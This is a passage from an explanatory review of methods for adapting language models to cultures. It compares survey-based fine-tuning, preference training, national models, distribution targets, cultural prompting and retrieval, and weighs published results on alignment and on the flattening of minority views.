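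*Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) includes a control of this kind. Its method, CLCA, uses simulated conversations instead of survey answers, on the theory that people learn much of their culture by watching and talking to others. GPT-4 first adapted everyday scenes to a culture, for example by moving a meeting from a bar in London to a teahouse in Suzhou. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then played the people in the scene, each with a private goal. GPT-4 removed poor conversations, and a model labelled each remark with the speaker's intention and any cultural expectation behind it. The researchers then used LoRA to train smaller models to continue the conversations and explain the speakers' intentions.

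The test used 44 World Values Survey questions on social values and norms in the United Kingdom, China, Germany, Mexico and Japan. Each model answered as 1,000 personas per country. The researchers compared the model's answers with people's using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the answer options.

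| Model | Gap before training | Gap after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.511 | −0.090 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.552 | −0.043 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.532 | −0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.608 | −0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.593 | −0.015 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.608 | 0.603 | −0.005 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.488 | +0.006 |

Fine-tuning brought six of the seven models closer to the survey, but only Llama 3.1 8B moved much closer. It correctly predicted 39.7% of individual respondents' answers, up from 31.6%. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, but before fine-tuning it was already closer to the survey than any other model was afterward. A developer might therefore gain more by switching models than by fine-tuning.

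As a control, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych trained Llama 3.1 8B on conversations about mathematics. The gap still shrank by 0.019, about a fifth of the improvement from the cultural conversations, so most of the gain for this model seems to come from the cultural content. The smaller gains in the table are less convincing, since Mistral and Llama 3.2 1B improved less than Llama 3.1 8B did from mathematics alone. The scoring also counted refusals as wrong answers, so any training that made a model refuse less would have raised its score.

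Training on both tasks together reduced the gap by 0.090, while training on conversations alone reduced it by 0.031 and training on intentions alone had almost no effect. The reduction fell to 0.039 when Qwen2.5 32B wrote the conversations instead of Llama 3.1 70B.

The main weakness of simulated conversations is that they contain only what the larger model learned from its frozen corpus, plus the summaries of each culture that the researchers put in its prompt. One of those summaries drew on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on the World Values Survey, so the training data was not fully independent of the test. CLCA can pass knowledge from a large model to a small one, but it cannot supply a custom that the large model never learned or a change that came after its cutoff. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych also warn that role-play can produce caricatures, and they left poorly documented cultures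 for later work.

### Separate components and a self-correcting loop

Li, Sitaram and colleagues found that one model for nine populations did worse than nine separate ones, perhaps because what it learned about one population interfered with what it learned about another. This might be avoided by giving a single model specialised parts. *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) attached twelve small networks, called experts, to the open model Qwen3-32B.

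The experts are divided by aspects of communication rather than by culture. Four deal with how much a speaker leaves unsaid, four with politeness and social distance, and four with how values affect which words and topics are acceptable. Two cultures that both favour indirect speech could therefore share an expert. Before the text reaches the experts, the system separates its plain meaning from explicit cultural markers, such as idioms and titles, and from subtler signs, such as tone. Training makes the internal representations of texts from the same culture more similar and those of texts from different cultures less similar.

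CALM also has a self-correcting loop, which works as follows:

1. The system forms a cultural profile from the input and writes an answer.
2. It estimates which cultural profile that answer reflects.
3. It calculates how similar the two profiles are.
4. If the similarity is below a set threshold, it revises the first profile and answers again. It does this at most once.

On CultureAtlas, a collection of true and false statements about customs around the world, CALM had an F1 score of 89.1, compared with 85.3 without the loop and 93.1 for GPT-4. (F1 combines the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct.) CALM was better than GPT-4 at matching hate speech labels from people in five English-speaking countries, with an accuracy of 83.7% against 78.2%.

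Shen and colleagues say that this design allows "continual adaptation", but their main tests use fixed datasets, so they do not measure how well the model adapts as norms change over time. The loop also compares the model's answer only with the model's own profile of the culture. If people in Singapore changed their minds about what counts as an insult, the answer and the profile would be out of date in the same way, and the loop would not correct the error. Shen and colleagues list change over time as a subject for future work.

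### Training on the judgements of local people

In preference training, people from the culture can judge a model's answers. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) did this in *CARE* for Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, using 3,490 questions.

Existing datasets had very few questions about norms, so the researchers asked international students to write some. The students looked for ideas in posts about culture shock, because people tend to notice their own customs when they go somewhere that lacks them. The results show that little of this knowledge is on the web. Native speakers could answer 87% to 100% of the questions about norms without looking anything up, but when the researchers searched Google for the answers, even the best of the top ten pages averaged only 2.3 to 2.7 out of 10.

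Native speakers then rated answers from nine models on a scale from 1 to 10, according to how well they fitted local expectations. The best and worst answers to each question became a training pair. Most of the experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

p is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss. At the start p equals p₀, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β set to 1, doubling the probability of the better answer and halving the probability of the worse one raises σ to 0.8 and cuts the loss to 0.22.

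GPT-4o scored the trained models on 150 new questions per culture by comparing their answers with human ones. Its scores agreed closely with the scores native speakers gave.

| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.90 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
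| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference training helps most when a model already has some knowledge of the culture. Mistral's results fit this conclusion, since it started with a low score and barely improved. But Llama seems to contradict it, having started almost as low and gained more than any other model. Perhaps Llama had more knowledge than its starting score showed.

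Their experiment with Japanese text supports the idea better. Other researchers had continued the pre-training of Llama 3.1 8B on a large Japanese corpus and then taught it to follow instructions in Japanese. This raised its score from 2.63 to 5.69. Preference training then added only 0.32, bringing the score to 6.01, compared with 5.82 for Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large. When a model's training data contains little about a society, adding more text seems to help far more than preference training.

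Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators did most of the rating. Further raters largely agreed with them, but two people can hardly represent the Arab world. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2025 paper, describes a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which contains preferences from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its annotators needed some English. They were also told not to write prompts about politics, human rights and certain other subjects, so the dataset leaves out some of the matters on which societies disagree most.

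Surveys do cover those matters, but *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) points out that they record positions on a scale, not choices between two responses. *PLURAL* (2026) gets around this by generating artificial preference pairs from real survey respondents' answers and training a separate model for each country. It tests the models against GLOBE, a separate study of more than 17,000 managers in 62 societies, so a model cannot do well just by repeating its training survey.

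Cultural fine-tuning depends on data collected in the country concerned. Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, note that the countries furthest from a model's default values rarely have such data. Paying annotators need not be the main obstacle. *CuBEs* (2026), a study with at least five annotators from each of 12 cultures, lists hourly rates from $5 in India to $15 in Germany and Canada.

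### Building a model locally

Some governments and companies have trained models from scratch, partly for control, although this is much more expensive than fine-tuning. Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian company Sarvam AI, warned in November 2026 that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony", according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He also argued that India needs models made for its own languages.

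India's government supports several such projects through its IndiaAI Mission. In September 2025 it awarded about 989 crore rupees, then worth roughly $110 million, to BharatGen, a group of Indian universities and institutes, as Agarwal (2025) reported in *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*. The money is for a series of models, but it is still vastly more than the price of a $6 fine-tuning job.

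The newest Indian model is Chariot-1, which the start-up Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched on 26 November 2026. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it has 11 billion parameters and uses 4 billion for each token. The company pre-trained it from scratch in India. Its main innovation is a common alphabet that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts with 350 letters. *India Unveils Home-Grown Chariot-1 AI Models* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that this cuts the number of tokens needed for Indian text by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's GPT tokeniser. The alphabet also improves performance in Indian languages by 5% to 8% for the same amount of computing.

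The South African start-up Vambo AI released MORENA, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in October 2026. The company trained it from scratch for English, French and 12 African languages, including Hausa, Yorùbá, isiZulu and Kiswahili. allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) reports the company's claim that MORENA models African text better than a Google model eight times its size. Vambo AI recommends that users fine-tune MORENA, so a local model may be the starting point for cultural fine-tuning rather than a replacement for it.

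The launch reports list the languages of both models but not the books, websites or recordings used to train them. BharatGen has given a little more detail about Param-1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model from 2025. It was trained on 5 trillion tokens of English and Hindi, according to Daily Excelsior's *India's Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission*. That figure doesn't show how much of the text came from India. A Hindi translation of an American website would teach a model Hindi but not much about Indian life.

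The results announced for these models concern language and efficiency, not values. Those for Sarvam's largest model don't cover values either; IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products* quotes its scores in general knowledge and mathematics. A model's skill in a language is a poor guide even to its factual knowledge of the country where that language is spoken. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that models often did better on facts about China, India and Japan than on facts about Germany or Spain, although they performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi.

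*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) tested an earlier group of national models on country-specific questions in six languages, and judged how well the answers fitted local norms and common understanding. GPT-4o matched or beat the national models, including South Korea's HyperClovaX. Typhoon, a version of Llama 3 adapted for Thailand, did worse on the Thai questions than similar-sized Chinese and South Korean models not designed for Thailand. According to the study, national models still have practical value. But its results agree with the earlier finding that DeepSeek-R1 is not especially close to Chinese opinion, and they suggest that a model does not pick up a country's values just because it was built there or for its people.

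The new models would be fairly simple to test directly. The World Values Survey has covered both India and Zimbabwe, where many people speak ChiShona and isiNdebele, two of MORENA's languages. Researchers could ask Chariot-1 and MORENA the survey's questions in those countries' languages and check whether their answers are closer than a foreign model's to the answers people there gave.

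## Does cultural fine-tuning capture a population or only its majority?

Suppose 50% of a country's people choose answer A to a survey question, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. One model always answers A, and matches a randomly chosen respondent 50% of the time. Another gives the three answers in exactly the proportions that people do, and matches a respondent less often:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

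The second model scores 38%, below the first model's 50%, even though it reproduces the population's distribution of answers exactly and the first omits the answers of half the population. No split of opinion reverses this order, so a test that counts matches with individual respondents favours a model that gives everyone the same answer. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions and ranks the second model higher. If A, B and C are steps on a scale, the first model's normalised distance is 0.35 and the second's is 0.

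Uniform answers also score well on real data. Ziaei calculated that always giving the most common answer to each question would correctly predict 52.6% of survey answers from twelve countries, about as many as GPT-4o did. Giving each country's most common answer would get 63.2% right, although this calculation uses the test answers. None of the 16 models in the study reached that figure. The most accurate, a Tulu 3 model with 70 billion parameters, improved from 49.7% to 57.9% after further training on survey answers. The same training cut the spread of its answers from 64% of the human spread to 50%. For Nigeria, the model kept only 11% of the spread, compared with 70% to 87% for the Western, industrialised countries in the sample.

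### Higher alignment, fewer different answers

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured this loss directly. They fine-tuned six open models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on World Values Survey answers from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. Every model then answered 31 questions as each of 80 other respondents per country, given a persona prompt with the person's region, age, sex, education, social class and marital status.

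Their two scores, alignment and diversity, use the same measure of how similar two answers are. For ordered options, it is the formula Zahraei and colleagues used to score accuracy, which falls from 1 to 0 as two answers move apart on the scale. For unordered options, it is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answer in the role of a respondent and that respondent's real answer. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's answers in the roles of people from different countries. The researchers multiplied both scores by 100.

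Fine-tuning raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but their diversity scores fell from a range of 17.5 to 31.2 to a range of 0.5 to 10.6. Real people scored 37.9, so the models varied too little even before fine-tuning. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) had already found that untuned models place all countries close together, near the middle of nearly every scale. A version of Gemma 2 had the lowest diversity score, 0.5, and gained only about two points in alignment. It gave practically the same answers whatever country the prompt named.

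| | Options used per question, before | After | Answers that match the most common human one, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.48 | 1.07 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.66 | 1.06 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.39 | 1.42 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.64 | 1.19 | 40.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31 | 1.65 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.06 | 1.51 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
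| People | 3.61 | – | 50.0% | – |

The table suggests that the models often miss even the majority's answer, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that they anchor to it. A model that always gave the most common human answer would score 100% in the last column. After fine-tuning, Gemma 2 used barely more than one option per question, and that option was the most common human answer less than half the time.

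For example, when asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of human respondents said "Trust somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues call this a cautious choice, close to most people's views. But the majority answer would have scored about 0.05 higher on their own similarity measure, so the pursuit of a high score does not explain the models' choice.

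The effect on small groups depended on which countries were in the training data. After training on all 14 countries, three of the six models came closer to the Nigerian group they matched worst, and three moved further away. The researchers also trained the models without data from the United States and Australia. This should have given the other countries more influence, but all six models then matched the Nigerian group less well than before any fine-tuning.

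### Is the flattening in the model or in the test?

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer. A fine-tuned model that had learned the 50/30/20 split perfectly would still answer A every time. The original models' answers varied more, also at temperature 0, but some of that variation may have been noise. The test therefore cannot distinguish a model that has lost the minority answers from one that gives them sensible probabilities but never outputs them.

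At temperature 1, a model picks answers according to its own probabilities, so any minority answers hidden at temperature 0 should appear. When Ziaei raised the Tulu model's temperature from 0 to 1, only 3.7% of its answers changed, and their spread rose from 50% to 51% of the human figure. In a smaller Qwen model, the spread rose from 62% to 65%. The probabilities themselves had therefore narrowed in these two models. But both had learned the survey answers through preference training, while Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and report no such temperature comparison.

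Zhang and colleagues also propose a cause inside the network. Training tends to find simple solutions that vary in only a few independent directions, which researchers call a low-rank bias. They suggest that pre-training has already used most of the available directions, so fine-tuning has to fit all 14 countries into the few that remain, where the strongest pattern in the data displaces the weaker ones.

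To look for signs of this, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question and pooled them into one set per model. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in the original model's set remained after fine-tuning. There were usually less than half as many newly active neurons as there were neurons in the original set.

This evidence is consistent with the account but does not prove causation, and Zhang and colleagues offer the account only as an interpretation. A model that gives everyone the same answer has fewer distinctions to compute, so the narrow activity could result from flattening rather than cause it. Counting active neurons also gives only a rough estimate of the number of independent directions. The experiment covered one training recipe with very few respondents per country, and larger samples or other methods might preserve more variety.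 Larger models alone may not, since Ziaei found a similar loss at 70 billion parameters.

### Moving the error from one group to another

A developer might try to avoid these problems by correcting only the groups that a model describes worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with the 63 personas and the question about God described earlier. They compared Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and found no sign that models do best on their home countries. Qwen's average distance from Chinese respondents was 0.436, the largest of the nine model-country pairs. Bielik was closer to China (0.173) than to Slovakia (0.249), which stood in for Poland because the survey wave has no Polish data.

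About 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest importance, so a model can get close to them by answering 1 or 2 to everything. Bielik's result therefore does not show that it reproduces Chinese views especially well. American answers cluster at both ends of the scale, which makes them harder to imitate. The figures for Gemma need caution because they seem inconsistent. Czolgowski and Iyasele report a distance of 0.199 from Chinese respondents, but also that Gemma answered 7 for almost every persona. Chinese answers average 2.8, so a model that always answered 7 would be at least 0.47 away.

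The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen, each on the five personas it had described worst. For Bielik, all five were Americans aged 18 to 64. The training examples paired 236 questions on subjects other than religion with each group's most common answer, so they did not include the test question.

| Bielik's personas | Number | Average change in distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
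| Americans used in training | 5 | −16.8% | 5 | 0 |
| Other Americans | 12 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |
| Slovaks | 23 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |

All five target groups improved, but the Chinese groups got much worse. Bielik's five worst personas were now all Chinese, and four of them were aged 65 or over. For Chinese men of that age with little education, the distance more than tripled, to 0.439. The change across the 58 personas outside the training set was not statistically significant, because the Slovak improvements partly cancelled the Chinese losses. Bielik's mean distance over all 63 personas, calculated from the published averages, rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245.

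Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this to a general push towards higher numbers. Slovaks and Americans attach similar importance to God on average, so the push improved results for Slovaks, who were not in the training data. It did not reliably improve results for other Americans, which suggests the model had not learned anything specific to Americans.

Qwen's results are harder to explain. Training on Chinese personas made four of the five targets worse and increased their average distance by 13.9%, while American personas improved by 13.5%. The researchers suggest that Qwen's small size and earlier post-training interfered. Qwen may instead have learned to prefer certain numbers from questions with different scales.

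With LoRA, a developer could load the added weights only for American users and leave the Chinese answers unchanged. That would limit the damage, but the mixed results for other Americans suggest that five groups are too few to represent a country. These findings also rest on a single question about religion and only three countries.

### Can stories add what surveys leave out?

If fine-tuning captures a culture, a model trained on Korean survey answers should be better at telling offensive Korean posts from inoffensive ones than a model trained on Turkish answers. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this for ten cultures. It followed CultureLLM's survey-based method, used LoRA to train a separate set of weights for each culture, and tested each set on offensive and inoffensive text from all ten.

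The distinctiveness score divides the result of a culture's own weights by the best result that any of the ten sets of weights achieved on that culture's texts. If the Korean weights score 30 on Korean posts and the Turkish weights score 40, the best of the ten, the ratio is 0.75. The average over all cultures is 1 when every set does best on its own culture's texts. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.76, and the grid of results showed no clear advantage for weights tested on their own culture.

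Adilazuarda and colleagues then added two kinds of text to the survey data: Wikipedia articles about each culture, and examples from NormAd, which apply social norms to everyday situations. These examples can show how to act on a value that a survey records, such as what a guest who respects elders should do when an older relative enters the room. Adding NormAd raised Llama's distinctiveness from 0.76 to 0.89 and its score for detecting offensive text from 29.6 to 40.9. Gemma 2's distinctiveness rose only from 0.81 to 0.83 and Qwen2.5's from 0.92 to 0.94, and their detection scores hardly changed. In every model, distinctiveness was lower with all three sources than with just the survey data and NormAd.

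Ten identical sets of weights would get a perfect distinctiveness score of 1, because none would outperform any other. Qwen's high score may therefore mean that training barely changed it. The improvement in Llama's detection score is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the distinctiveness ratio.

The same experiments cast doubt on the apparent gains from survey training. Survey data alone left the instruction-tuned Llama at about 30, roughly where it started. The version without instruction tuning improved from 23.8 to 27.2, but its share of unusable answers also fell, from 20.1% to 14.7%. In Gemma and Qwen, survey training eliminated unusable answers. As with CultureLLM, part of the gain probably comes just from practice in answering.

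Adilazuarda and colleagues also report that cultural fine-tuning interfered with factual knowledge, which they measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The instruction-tuned Llama scored 45.4 before training, 42.8 after training on survey data and 50.4 when NormAd was added. Gemma scored 45.3 with survey data, 8.1 with NormAd alone and 64.9 with all three sources. Guessing among four options would score about 25, so 8.1 probably means that the model had stopped giving answers in a usable form. Stories about manners are very unlikely to have removed or restored that much knowledge of subjects such as biology and mathematics. These results show that cultural fine-tuning can disrupt other abilities, but they are weak evidence that it erases facts.

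### Do survey answers predict behaviour?

Survey scores are useful to a developer only if they stay stable when the wording or the task changes. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. Neither change affects the meaning, but the models' answers, scored from 0 to 1, often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

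The response format can even create the appearance of a value. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they compared 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced choice might have revealed a slight preference that the model doesn't otherwise express, but it can't show that the preference would affect anything the model does.

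In another, indirect test, GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs that reflected opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models rated which applicant was preferable. Asking the models for reasons before the rating strongly changed their preferences between long-term and short-term thinking but hardly affected their preferences about hierarchy, so some of their apparent values are evidently much more stable than others.

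Models told which country to represent still answered differently from its people. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from each other. Prompts that the researchers optimised with examples cut this ratio to 1.94. By this measure, people in another country would still have been a better guide than the model. Some of the gap may arise because the comparison used single answers from a model but averages over many people, and averages lie closer together.

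Khan and colleagues acknowledge that these findings don't invalidate the survey method. People's answers also depend on the format, and the study did not measure how much the same changes would have affected people's answers. None of the five models had gone through cultural fine-tuning, and all are now old. Comparing a model before and after training is also safer than comparing different models, because the format stays the same. But alignment gains as small as the 2 to 12 points out of 100 that Zhang and colleagues found might change considerably with a different format. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with reversed options and several wordings.

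There is even less evidence about open conversation. Training on survey data did little or nothing to improve the detection of offensive text, a task closer to ordinary use than answering a survey. Adilazuarda and colleagues note that people's stated attitudes are also an imperfect guide to their conduct. A model could match a country's views on divorce and still give users there the same marriage advice it gives everyone else, and none of the studies in this section tested for that.

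### Training on the whole distribution

Flattening may be a fault of particular training targets and not of fine-tuning itself. CultureLLM gave the model one answer per population, and Czolgowski and Iyasele used each group's most common answer. A developer can instead train the model to reproduce the share of people who chose each option. This version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error:

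loss = Σ p(k) · log( p(k) / q(k) )

Here p(k) is the share of people who chose option k, and q(k) is the probability the model gives it. For the population that splits 50/30/20, a model that gives the options probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.28, and one that gives 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 has a loss of 0.02. If the training target were the majority answer alone, the losses would be 0.02 and 0.51, and training would push the model towards the first set of probabilities.

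Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) compared these targets in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*. They trained models on 3,229 questions from American opinion polls, with separate answers for 22 groups defined by traits such as education, religion or party. The table gives the average normalised distance for Llama 2 7B on a different set of poll questions.

| Training target | Distance from people's answers |
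|---|---|
| None | 0.173 |
| Most common answer only | 0.163 |
| Copies of each answer in proportion to its share | 0.107 |
| Whole distribution | 0.106 |
| For comparison: a fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 |

Training on the most common answer closed about 7% of the gap between the untrained model and the best achievable result, while training on the whole distribution of answers closed 47%. Repeating each answer in proportion to its share did almost as well, so a dataset of individual answers can preserve minority views if it contains enough of them. Suh and colleagues also read the model's probabilities directly, which avoids the problem with temperature 0.

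The gains extended to groups outside the training data. The training set had no separate answers by age, yet fine-tuning narrowed the gap for age groups by about 45% on average. The fine-tuned model also distinguished between levels of education, and its predictions for one level fitted people with similar schooling better than people with very different schooling. Suh and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8, so a low-rank update to the weights evidently doesn't cause flattening by itself. Their method even worked on a chat version of Llama 2, reducing the distance from 0.308 after post-training to 0.109.

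These polls cover one country, where differences between groups may be smaller than differences between nations. Cao, Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to the World Values Survey in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025). They trained seven models on answers from 46 countries and tested them on new questions and new countries, including eight in Africa. For the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the average distance fell from 0.136 to 0.067.

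Cao and colleagues then replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. The fine-tuned model's distance rose only to 0.076, so about 87% of the improvement remained. On new questions about the African countries, the distance was 0.080 with the right country and 0.082 with a random one. Most of the gain came from learning how people in general spread their answers, rather than how countries differ. With or without fine-tuning, all the models' answers varied less between countries than people's answers do.

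Training on distributions can therefore restore disagreement within a population but still leave different populations too similar. The training method also matters. Ziaei used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers, with a reward meant to favour the right distribution. Accuracy rose by 9.1 percentage points, but the spread fell from 73% of the human figure to 21%. Mixing a fine-tuned model's answers with an unaligned model's worked better, raising the spread from 51% to 62% overall, although Nigeria reached only 36%.

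Both successful studies trained and tested the probabilities that models give to lettered options. But someone in Lagos who asks a chatbot whether it is rude to arrive late gets one written reply. To represent a divided population, that reply would have to describe who disagrees and about what. Neither study tested whether training on survey percentages makes a model better at this.

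## Can cultural context supplied at the time of use replace training?

The simplest way to supply cultural information at the time of use is to name the culture in the prompt, which is called cultural prompting. Retrieval goes further by adding text about the culture to the prompt.

In one question from CultureLens, the test set that *The Culture Within* introduced, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to answer what the host should do with it. The table shows how the advice might change with the context. The percentages give the share of written advice that fitted the documented local norm across all 9,261 questions, which cover 75 countries.

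| Added to the question | Likely advice | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Open it right away | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| "This interaction takes place in Indonesia." | Open it later, if the model knows the custom | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |
| The country, and "Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving." | Open it later | 92.6% | 93.1% | 95.5% |

The researchers supplied the correct norm themselves, so the last row shows what retrieval could achieve if it always found the right text. Naming only the country helped much less. This approach looked better in a multiple-choice version, where the models picked the right option 76% to 87% of the time, so multiple-choice tests can make cultural prompting seem more effective than it is in ordinary use.

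### Naming a country in the prompt

Naming a country in a prompt can bring out knowledge that a model already has. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answers "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but correctly answers "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

The best-known early test of cultural prompting is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The final version came out in 2024 and covered five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. The researchers told each model to answer as an average person born and living in a given country, and asked the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. Across 107 countries and territories, GPT-4o's average distance from the real position fell from 2.42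 to 1.57. (Their map has a wider scale than the one Daryani and colleagues used, so the two sets of distances are not comparable.)

GPT-4o's answers moved closer to those of 71% of the countries. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 0.45 to 2.48 for Switzerland. The model's default answers were already close to Finnish ones, so almost any large change would have made them worse.

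Newer models show the same unevenness. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, with prompts for 13 combinations of language and country. They compared three ways of mentioning the country. For GPT-5.4, the normalised distance from people's answers started at about 0.34 and fell by:

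- 0.007 when the prompt gave the user's country
- 0.031 when it told the model to answer as if it came from that country
- 0.073 when it asked how someone from that country would answer

Asking for a prediction also worked best for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, which fits the earlier finding by Zahraei and colleagues. The wording made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and no version gained more than 0.019. These figures understate what the models have learned, because each model gave only one answer per question. People's answers are spread over several options, so even the best single answer could not fully match them.

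The gains were largest on religion and smallest on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated trust in India and missed the unusually high trust reported in China. Prompts for Jordan, Egypt and India helped a lot, while those for the United States, Britain and Canada helped little and made Qwen worse. The models seem to reproduce broad differences between countries better than finer ones.

Telling a model where the user lives can also lead it to caricature the culture. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, with and without a sentence saying where the user lived. The stories were more alike with the sentence, although only slightly so for GPT-4o, and another language model rated them as more stereotyped.

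Prompting in the local language is a gentler way to supply cultural context, but it is unreliable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that four models understated how much norms differ between societies, even when the prompt named the society. Prompting in local languages restored 22% to 69% of the missing variation. But in a closer check of four societies, it brought only two of the models closer to the real differences.

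### Letting software write the prompt

Since wording matters so much, a developer can have software search for a better prompt. In March 2026, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this with DSPy, a framework that treats the text of a prompt as something to optimise. In outline, the search works like this:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes several candidate instructions.
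2. The target model answers the ten map questions for a set of training countries under each instruction.
3. The software measures how far the answers are from those countries' real positions.
4. It uses the scores to choose or improve the instructions, and finally keeps the best one.

The researchers then tested the winning instruction on countries they had not used in the search. The table compares it with a hand-written prompt, "You are a citizen of [country]." Lower distances are better.

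| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
| Hand-written | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Optimised | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

Optimised prompts did better than the hand-written prompt for every model except Llama 3.3, and for Llama 4 optimisation more than halved the remaining distance. The results in the table depended on using a capable model, GPT-OSS 120B, to write the candidate prompts. When a 1-billion-parameter model wrote them, the same search produced worse prompts than the hand-written one for three of the five models.

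The gains also varied by country. For GPT-OSS 120B, the optimised prompt reduced the distance by 4.29 for Jordan and by 0.14 for the United States, compared with a prompt that named no country.

The final test used new countries but the same ten questions as the search, so an instruction could score well because it suits those questions. Eren and colleagues say that tests on longer writing and real documents are still needed. Like fine-tuning, the search needs survey data, but it produces text that anyone can read and edit.

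### How retrieval finds a norm

Retrieval adds information that the model may never have learned. A typical system has four parts:

1. **Store.** Software splits documents into passages. An encoder, a small model, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. **Query.** The system takes the user's question, sometimes rewrites it as a search query, and encodes it in the same way.
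3. **Ranking.** It compares the query with every passage and puts the closest first.
4. **Insertion.** It copies the top few passages into the model's input, and the model answers with them in view.

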